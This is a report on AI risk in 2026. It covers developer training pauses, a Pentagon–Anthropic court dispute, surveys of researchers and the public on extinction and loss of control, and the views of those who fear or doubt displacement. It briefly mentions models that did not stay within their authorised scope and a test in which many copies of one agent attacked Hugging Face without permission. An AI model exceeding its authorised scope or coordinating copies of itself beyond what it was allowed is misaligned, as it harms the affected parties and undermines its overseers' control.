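The developers' response in the following months is the clearest sign that people were still in charge. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and held back its largest planned run of that type until the 28th. Anthropic said it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

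These decisions were costly for companies in close competition, and no AI system prevented them. They are good evidence that developers could correct their systems in 2026, but weaker evidence about systems that hide their faults, because a company can only respond to problems it has found. Stopping a training run is also easier than withdrawing a system that hospitals, banks and armies already depend on.

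Each company could stop its own systems but could not make its rivals stop, and the pauses did not slow the whole industry. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development together. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Anthropic nonetheless finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, during the period in which METR found the company's progress had doubled in speed.

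### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought publicly over who could decide how Claude was used. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and objected to a private supplier setting limits. On 27 February, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut ties with it.

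Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked these measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she saw a contradiction in the government's case, because days before calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology. She also rejected the claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models once they were running in national security systems.

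The ruling did not require anyone to use Claude, and the government was still free to choose another supplier, as National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* points out. Anthropic had a narrower case pending in a Washington appeals court at the time, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* (2026).

A company, a government and a court were all trying to control an AI system, in a dispute over which humans would hold power through AI. The system itself was not a party to the dispute. Anthropic could refuse certain uses because the military wanted its product and the courts protected its right to object. A company in a country without independent courts might have had to give in.

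The dispute also hinted at how dependence can develop. The military was still using Claude in March, weeks after the president had ordered agencies to stop, because removing it from existing systems would take time. The Pentagon could eventually switch to another company's model, which would end its reliance on Anthropic but not on AI.

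## What experts and the public expect

Tests of today's AI systems cannot show whether people will still be able to overrule later systems in 2050, so researchers have collected forecasts from specialists and the public. The best-known question is when AGI will arrive, but the answers reveal little about who would hold power afterwards. Only a few surveys cover extinction, disempowerment or loss of control.

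### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series of expert surveys. Since 2016, it has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it received 2,778 replies, from about 15% of the researchers it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists three questions about the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent answered one of them.

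| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Logically, the last row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Researchers also disagreed widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%.

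All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers do not show how many respondents expected humans to survive but lose power. A dictator using AI to rule everyone else would probably not count as either, since the questions concern the human species as a whole.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question, the first in the table, rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

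The doubling makes the change look bigger than it was. People favour round numbers, so many answer exactly 5% or 10%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more. If only a few in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

The same researchers worried more about how people would use AI than about what AI would do by itself. When asked about the next thirty years, 46% had substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Around 70% had that level of concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and about growing inequality. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words, though someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more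 about something else.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. They worried most often about concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies were.

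### How wording moves the answers

The largest known effect of wording is on dates. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. An occupation is mostly a set of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify, though some respondents may have been thinking about law and custom as well as ability. A reader's impression of what researchers expect would depend heavily on which date they saw.

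Who is asked can affect the answers even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked people at a Harvard event on the subject almost the same question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. The attendees had chosen to come, and the Harvard question also asked them to assume that AI development continued "unimpeded".

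*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a mistake in how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported its panel's answers to a question about three possible speeds of AI progress. FRI asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030, then described the answers as if they were the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress would be moderate, but expecting a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid", would have answered 20%.

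### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

FRI regularly surveys a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. FRI recruits the members itself, so the panel has no response rate in the usual sense. In spring 2026, FRI asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Level 10, the highest, is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

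This is the closest any of these surveys comes to comparing AI with the rise of human dominance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts on average gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups thought level 8 most likely. But the scale measures impact regardless of who is in charge, so AI that ended disease and did most of the world's work under human direction might also reach level 10.

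A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about a catastrophe in which AI killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives median answers. The first two rows are from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. The others are from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and are conditional on slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
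|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are lower than those of AI Impacts partly because the question leaves out any loss of power that most people survive. Estimates also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. When FRI asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert put the probability at 62%.

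The panel's median expert also gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports a separate MIT AI Risk Initiative survey in which 272 experts gave an 18% chance that AI-driven concentration of power would cause mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030.

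An earlier FRI project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, asked directly about human control. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045. The sceptics also expected displacement, but their median answer was 2450. The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is.

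### Public opinion

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would advance beyond human control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity. At least a tenth of the sample therefore expected people to lose control of AI without expecting it to destroy them. YouGov surveys volunteers from an online panel and weights their answers to match the population, so the poll has no ordinary response rate.

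Nobody can convert "somewhat likely" into a percentage, because one person may mean 20% and another 70%. The same problem affects a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% thought it "very plausible" that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% chose "somewhat plausible", but respondents could have considered the risk plausible and still thought it improbable.

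The public is more pessimistic about AI than experts are. In FRI's panel, members of the public gave AI a smaller chance than experts did of having a very large impact, yet only 42% of them expected its effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about the same 20-year span and found that 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected a positive effect. The difference between the two public samples probably has more to do with who answered and which options they saw than with a change in opinion.

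### Those who fear displacement

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said in a 2025 interview that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. He knows of few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. His favourite example is a baby and its mother, and he has suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI. Babies have this control because their mothers want to look after them, which suggests that motives matter at least as much as intelligence.

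Warnings from inside AI companies became much more prominent in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, supported him, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expressed related fears that month in his essay *An Alien Mind*.

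Individual estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions. Several of the estimates below come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

| Person | Outcome | Chance | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction | 10–20% | 30 years from 2024 | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | More than 10% | Next decade | None stated |
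| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Max Tegmark, MIT | Loss of control | "Way above 50%" | Next few decades | Unrestrained race to build superintelligent robots |

Tegmark's figure is from CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, which also quotes Kokotajlo, who fears that developers will lose control of their systems. He thinks keeping control would be dangerous too, because a tiny group would then command "a new artificial species". In that case the comparison with species would describe the machines' abilities, but a few people would hold the power.

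Dario Amodei prefers a comparison with nations. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he asks how a national security adviser should assess such a country if it suddenly appeared, with perhaps 50 million people more capable than any Nobel laureate. Its inhabitants might turn on everyone else, or a dictator might use them to dominate other states, so the comparison covers both kinds of power shift. It also makes AI sound like something governments already know how to handle, through treaties, spying and deterrence. But no existing country consists entirely of geniuses who think many times faster than humans, and if AI were that far ahead, the comparison with other species might be more accurate.

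### Those who doubt it

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans have this wish because they evolved as social animals competing for status, and that machines need not have it. Their argument doesn't rule out that a machine without this wish might still seek power as a means to its goals. LeCun also doubts that today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

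Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares that doubt about language models but does not find it reassuring. He argued in 2023 that people should separate the risks of AI from the risks of AGI, because an unreliable system can do great harm once millions depend on it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that current systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

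Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. He attributed the idea's popularity to science fiction and put the risk in the same class as an alien landing. His scepticism does not depend on AI being weak, since he has suggested that AGI may already exist. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he sees AI systems as tools. He thinks they can do a lot of damage, as a badly designed toy can choke a child, but have no independent goals.

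Kaplan blames OpenAI's poor test design for the attack on Hugging Face, and says the thousand "agents" were really one program running many times in parallel. The errors in the test support his criticism of OpenAI, but copies of one program that coordinate without permission can do damage whether or not they have goals in any deeper sense.

Writing in *Noema* in December 2025, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, criticized predictions of superintelligence as a bid for power by the people who build AI. If the public believes a godlike machine is inevitable, he argued, it may leave the future to the few companies that claim to understand it, and pay less attention to what those companies are doing now. His argument resembles Bahrami's and has the same limit, since a self-serving forecast can still be right.

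### What these judgements are worth

Forecasters have no track record of predicting when one kind of intelligence will displace another, because they have never had such an event to practise on. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that were settled within about a year. Their skill may carry over to forecasts about 2100, but nobody can check that in time for the result to be useful.

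Selection bias affects the results for every group. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey round, about 760 researchers gave a chance of 10% or more, but they were only about 4% of those invited. The others' views are mostly unknown, though in 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups it could compare had replied at similar rates. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. Safety researchers, by contrast, are overrepresented in the interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research released with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. Palisade acknowledges this, and that it used its own contacts.

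People on both sides have interests at stake. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Self-interest explains Coxon's warning less well, since he gave up his job. On the other side, LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, and firms that want to avoid regulation benefit when experts dismiss the danger.

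Many similar answers may also come from one source. When Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models gave loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers. They were probably repeating what people had written, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys or experts. Human respondents who have read about earlier surveys may do the same.

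Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an old suspicion that people always predict AGI is 15 to 25 years away. In AI Impacts' surveys, however, the predicted date for machines doing every task moved from 2059 to 2042 between 2022 and 2024. In spring 2026, FRI's median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

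People who underestimate AI's abilities may also underestimate its danger. FRI's experts gave a median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that was five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow, so evidence of faster progress should raise their overall forecast. This doesn't always follow, because systems might improve quickly and still do what people ask.
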